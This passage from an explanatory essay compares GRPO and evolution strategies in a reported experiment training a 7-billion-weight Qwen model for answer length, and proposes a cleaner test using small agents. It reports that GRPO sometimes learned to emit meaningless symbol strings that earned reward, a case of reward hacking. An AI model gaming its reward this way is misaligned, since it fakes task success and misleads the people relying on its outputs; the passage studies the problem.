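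The algorithm's part in this is visible in an experiment that replaced the learning rule and kept the reward. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on how close the length of an answer came to that of a correct one. They compared GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to each question against one another, with evolution strategies, which don't use backpropagation. In each round, evolution strategies add random noise εₙ to all the weights to make 30 variants of the model, score each variant, and update the weights θ by

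θ ← θ + α × the average of Zₙεₙ,

where Zₙ is how far variant n's reward lies above or below the average, in standard deviations, and α sets the step size. Like the reward rule in the area 7a experiments, the method learns from a single number per attempt.

With little or no penalty for moving away from the original model, GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards with no penalty and never did this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that GRPO tries variations word by word, so it has many chances to find a symbol that is rewarded, whereas evolution strategies raise the average reward of a whole neighbourhood of models, and a model that cheats usually has neighbours that score badly. They say direct evidence for this explanation is still missing. A stronger penalty also stopped GRPO from cheating, so changing either the objective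 or the learning rule solved the problem.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing credit assignment, but it also changed the data, since the two methods learned from different answers. Producing nonsense symbols is also very different from having a value. Rules such as feedback alignment and predictive coding don't yet train large language models, so a cleaner test would have to start with small agents. Researchers could train one agent by backpropagation and another by feedback alignment on the same recorded choices, stop when both do equally well, and then place them in situations where two goals that both fit the recorded choices would lead to different actions.
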